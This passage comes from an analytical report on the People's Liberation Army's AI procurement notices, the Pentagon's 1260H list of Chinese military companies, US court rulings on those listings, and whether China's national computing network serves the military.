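The vendors in this category report no state ownership themselves, but McFaul and colleagues say many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so it would be wrong to call them all private.

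Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so either AI is a tiny part of that spending or, more likely, the large AI programmes don't appear in public notices.

The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, 20% more than in the same months of 2023. Full years can't be compared reliably because the dataset is missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records from 2020. The two counts can't be compared to measure growth, because the earlier sample also included purchases by state-owned defence companies.

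Secrecy could distort the results in either direction. The PLA probably gives its most sensitive projects to established defence groups and leaves those projects out of public notices, which would make the newcomers look more important than they are. But a firm that does well on a public contract can later win unpublished ones by invitation, and a company that never appears in the notices may still work for the military.

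The PLA's requests for bids give more detail about what it wants to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests for software that recognises people by their walk, tools that recover deleted data, and systems that create or detect deepfakes. CSET thinks the requests are so explicit because the PLA wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the arms industry. That makes sense, since the PLA could brief its usual contractors in private.

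Civilian universities also compete for military AI work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. The tasks included tracking fast-moving targets and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 US defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The name suggests arms makers, but the legal test is much broader. A commercial company can qualify in either of two ways:

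- The PLA or certain other state bodies, including SASAC, own it, control it or have an affiliation with it.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry. This can include a company that has an affiliation with MIIT, or one that knowingly receives state help through military industrial planning. Since a 2024 amendment it has also included winners of certain government industrial awards.

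According to Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the Pentagon's June 2026 1260H list has 188 entities. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States. A company with strong military ties can therefore be absent from the list because it has no American business.

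The 2024 amendment also requires the Pentagon to publish a reason for each listing. These are the reasons for some of the companies that build or run China's AI infrastructure, from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026):

| Company | Published reason |
|---|---|
| China Mobile, China Telecom | SASAC owns and controls them |
| China Unicom | SASAC controls it |
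| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT |
| Huawei | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; direct affiliation with MIIT |
| Inspur | Affiliation with MIIT, SASAC and SASTIND |
| Sugon | Indirect affiliation with MIIT, SASAC and the PLA |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |

Of the companies in this table, the Pentagon alleges a link to the PLA itself only for Sugon and Tencent, and it doesn't describe either link. None of these entries cites a contract, a product or a military customer. The notice is sometimes more specific, as when it lists Geosun, a smaller company, partly for holding a military production licence.

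A listing bars a company from Pentagon contracts, and from 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover its goods and services when the Pentagon buys them through other contractors, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). A listing doesn't freeze the company's assets, but it can damage the company's reputation long before the wider ban takes effect.

### The claims about Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026. The company argues in its petition that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. It also disputes its alleged affiliation with MIIT, arguing that the ministry is only its regulator and that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules.

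Alibaba's argument about MIIT is persuasive, because almost any technology company in China would qualify if regulation were enough. Its denial of any relationship with SASAC is harder to assess, because Alibaba, like Baidu and Tencent, invested in the listed arm of China Unicom, which SASAC controls. Those investments might be what the Pentagon means by the "indirect affiliation" of Alibaba and Baidu, but Tencent's entry doesn't mention SASAC.

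In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo making a more serious accusation, alleging that Alibaba had given the Chinese military technical support for operations against US targets. Alibaba called the claims complete nonsense. The Pentagon listed the company seven months later, but its published reasons don't include the memo's allegation. Officials may be keeping the evidence secret, or may not have had enough to use.

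Alibaba has won one related case. US law penalised Pentagon contractors for using lobbying firms that also represented companies on the list, and Alibaba lost dozens of lobbyists as a result. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge ruled that the government could not deny companies contracts just because their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba. Alibaba is still on the list, and its main case continues.

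DeepSeek is not on the list, but the US official who accused it of sharing user data with China's surveillance apparatus also said that it had supported military and intelligence operations. According to the official, procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times, but those records weren't published either. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so many of the records could describe another supplier installing one. Only the contracts themselves would show whether DeepSeek received any money or provided any help.

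The US government gave a different reason for barring its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek in October 2026. Officials cited the company's servers in China and the risk that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

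Diplomacy probably affects which companies the US government names, and when. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a list that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). President Trump was due to visit China in April, and the Pentagon listed both companies in June. Beijing protested, and two weeks later it announced sanctions on ten American companies with military business.

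### How much evidence judges have required

Several Chinese companies have challenged their listings in court, which has brought some of the Pentagon's evidence into the open.

Xiaomi, a phone maker, won the first important case in March 2021, under an older law with a narrower test. The Pentagon had relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The judge found that this was not substantial evidence of military ties and blocked the listing. He read "affiliated with" to require effective control or common ownership, and a state award shows neither. The Pentagon dropped the designation two months later.

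The drone maker DJI has found the newer law harder to beat. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a federal appeals court explained that "substantial evidence" means only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The Pentagon had to show that DJI knowingly received government help through a science and technology effort linked to military planning. It argued in three steps:

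1. The NDRC is part of China's military planning apparatus, because of its role in defence mobilisation. DJI didn't dispute this.
2. The NDRC had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article reported that such centres enjoyed tax breaks and cash subsidies.
3. DJI was therefore probably receiving those benefits.

The court accepted the inference, even though the article did not show that DJI had received a specific payment under the scheme. This standard is easy to meet, since the NDRC had recognised 1,636 such centres. DJI claimed that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell also had the status, but the court ruled that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

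DJI won on another point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation for that finding. The lower court had relied instead on evidence from other parts of the report. The appeals court held that judges can't supply an agency's reasons for it, and sent the question back to the lower court, which may examine the classified version.

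Four days later the same court decided *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a case about a maker of laser sensors for cars. The court ruled that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply before making its decision final. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would let companies hide their state ties, but Hesai was already on the list and knew officials were interested in it. The judges didn't decide whether the evidence was good enough, and they left the listing in place while the Pentagon fixes its procedure.

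A case brought by WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, shows why a chance to reply matters. AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held about 0.001% of WuXi, a stake worth around $200,000. The Pentagon claimed that AVIC held 5.32%, which the judge called "flat-out wrong". That figure was the share of an AVIC fund's portfolio invested in WuXi, and it overstated AVIC's stake by a factor of roughly 5,000.

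WuXi's supposed link to the PLA was no stronger. A WuXi subsidiary had been an outside laboratory for one drug study that a European drug company had applied to run at a PLA hospital. The judge temporarily blocked the designation in August 2026, and the Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November but kept the right to add it again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

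Judges require the Pentagon's evidence to be accurate, but under the newer law they don't require much evidence. Hesai and DJI remain on the Pentagon's list, though the courts did not find that either company had sold anything to the PLA. Alibaba's case could matter more for AI companies if the court decides whether regulation by MIIT counts as affiliation.

### Does the national computing network serve the armed forces?

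The network is publicly described as civilian. Bloomberg's account of the 2 trillion yuan plan mentions health care, transport and city management, but no military user. The known customers of city platforms include a court and a university start-up. This is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't use the network, since China would be unlikely to publicize a military customer.

The case for military use relies mostly on who owns and plans the network. The state carriers that would run most of the data centres are all on the Pentagon's list, but only because SASAC owns or controls them. The NDRC's role in defence mobilisation proves little, because the NDRC also plans water supply and power grids, and the same reasoning would make nearly all Chinese infrastructure military. A data centre's location in a military-civil fusion zone is also weak evidence, because the zone's other tenants may be ordinary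 businesses.

In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou on its trade blacklist, along with several chip companies, for supporting China's military modernisation. Such centres serve many scientific users, and weapons designers need the same kinds of simulation as civilian engineers. The network for AI computing could attract military users in the same way, but the 2021 decision isn't evidence that it has.

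Universities are the most likely route for public computing power to reach military projects. Shanghai's public computing platform serves universities, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University has won defence contracts for AI. One of its researchers could plausibly train a model for a military project on the platform's subsidised chips. There is no public record of this happening, and the university may use its own machines for such work.

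The PLA also has good reasons to avoid a shared network for secret work. Its classified data would travel over lines and machines that commercial companies manage, and a scheduling system would record the jobs. The PLA could more safely build its own data centres or rent an entire isolated one from a carrier. It could more easily use shared machines for logistics, translation and unclassified research.

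China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and facilities, presumably including both public and private data centres. A large civilian network therefore adds to the computing power the PLA could use in a war or other emergency, whether or not it uses any of that network now.

Outsiders can't measure current military use, and ChinaTalk's estimate of computing demand doesn't separate military use from surveillance and industrial use. The operators' customer contracts and job logs would be far better evidence, but they aren't public. Even those might show only that a university rented 500 chips for a month, not what it trained on them.
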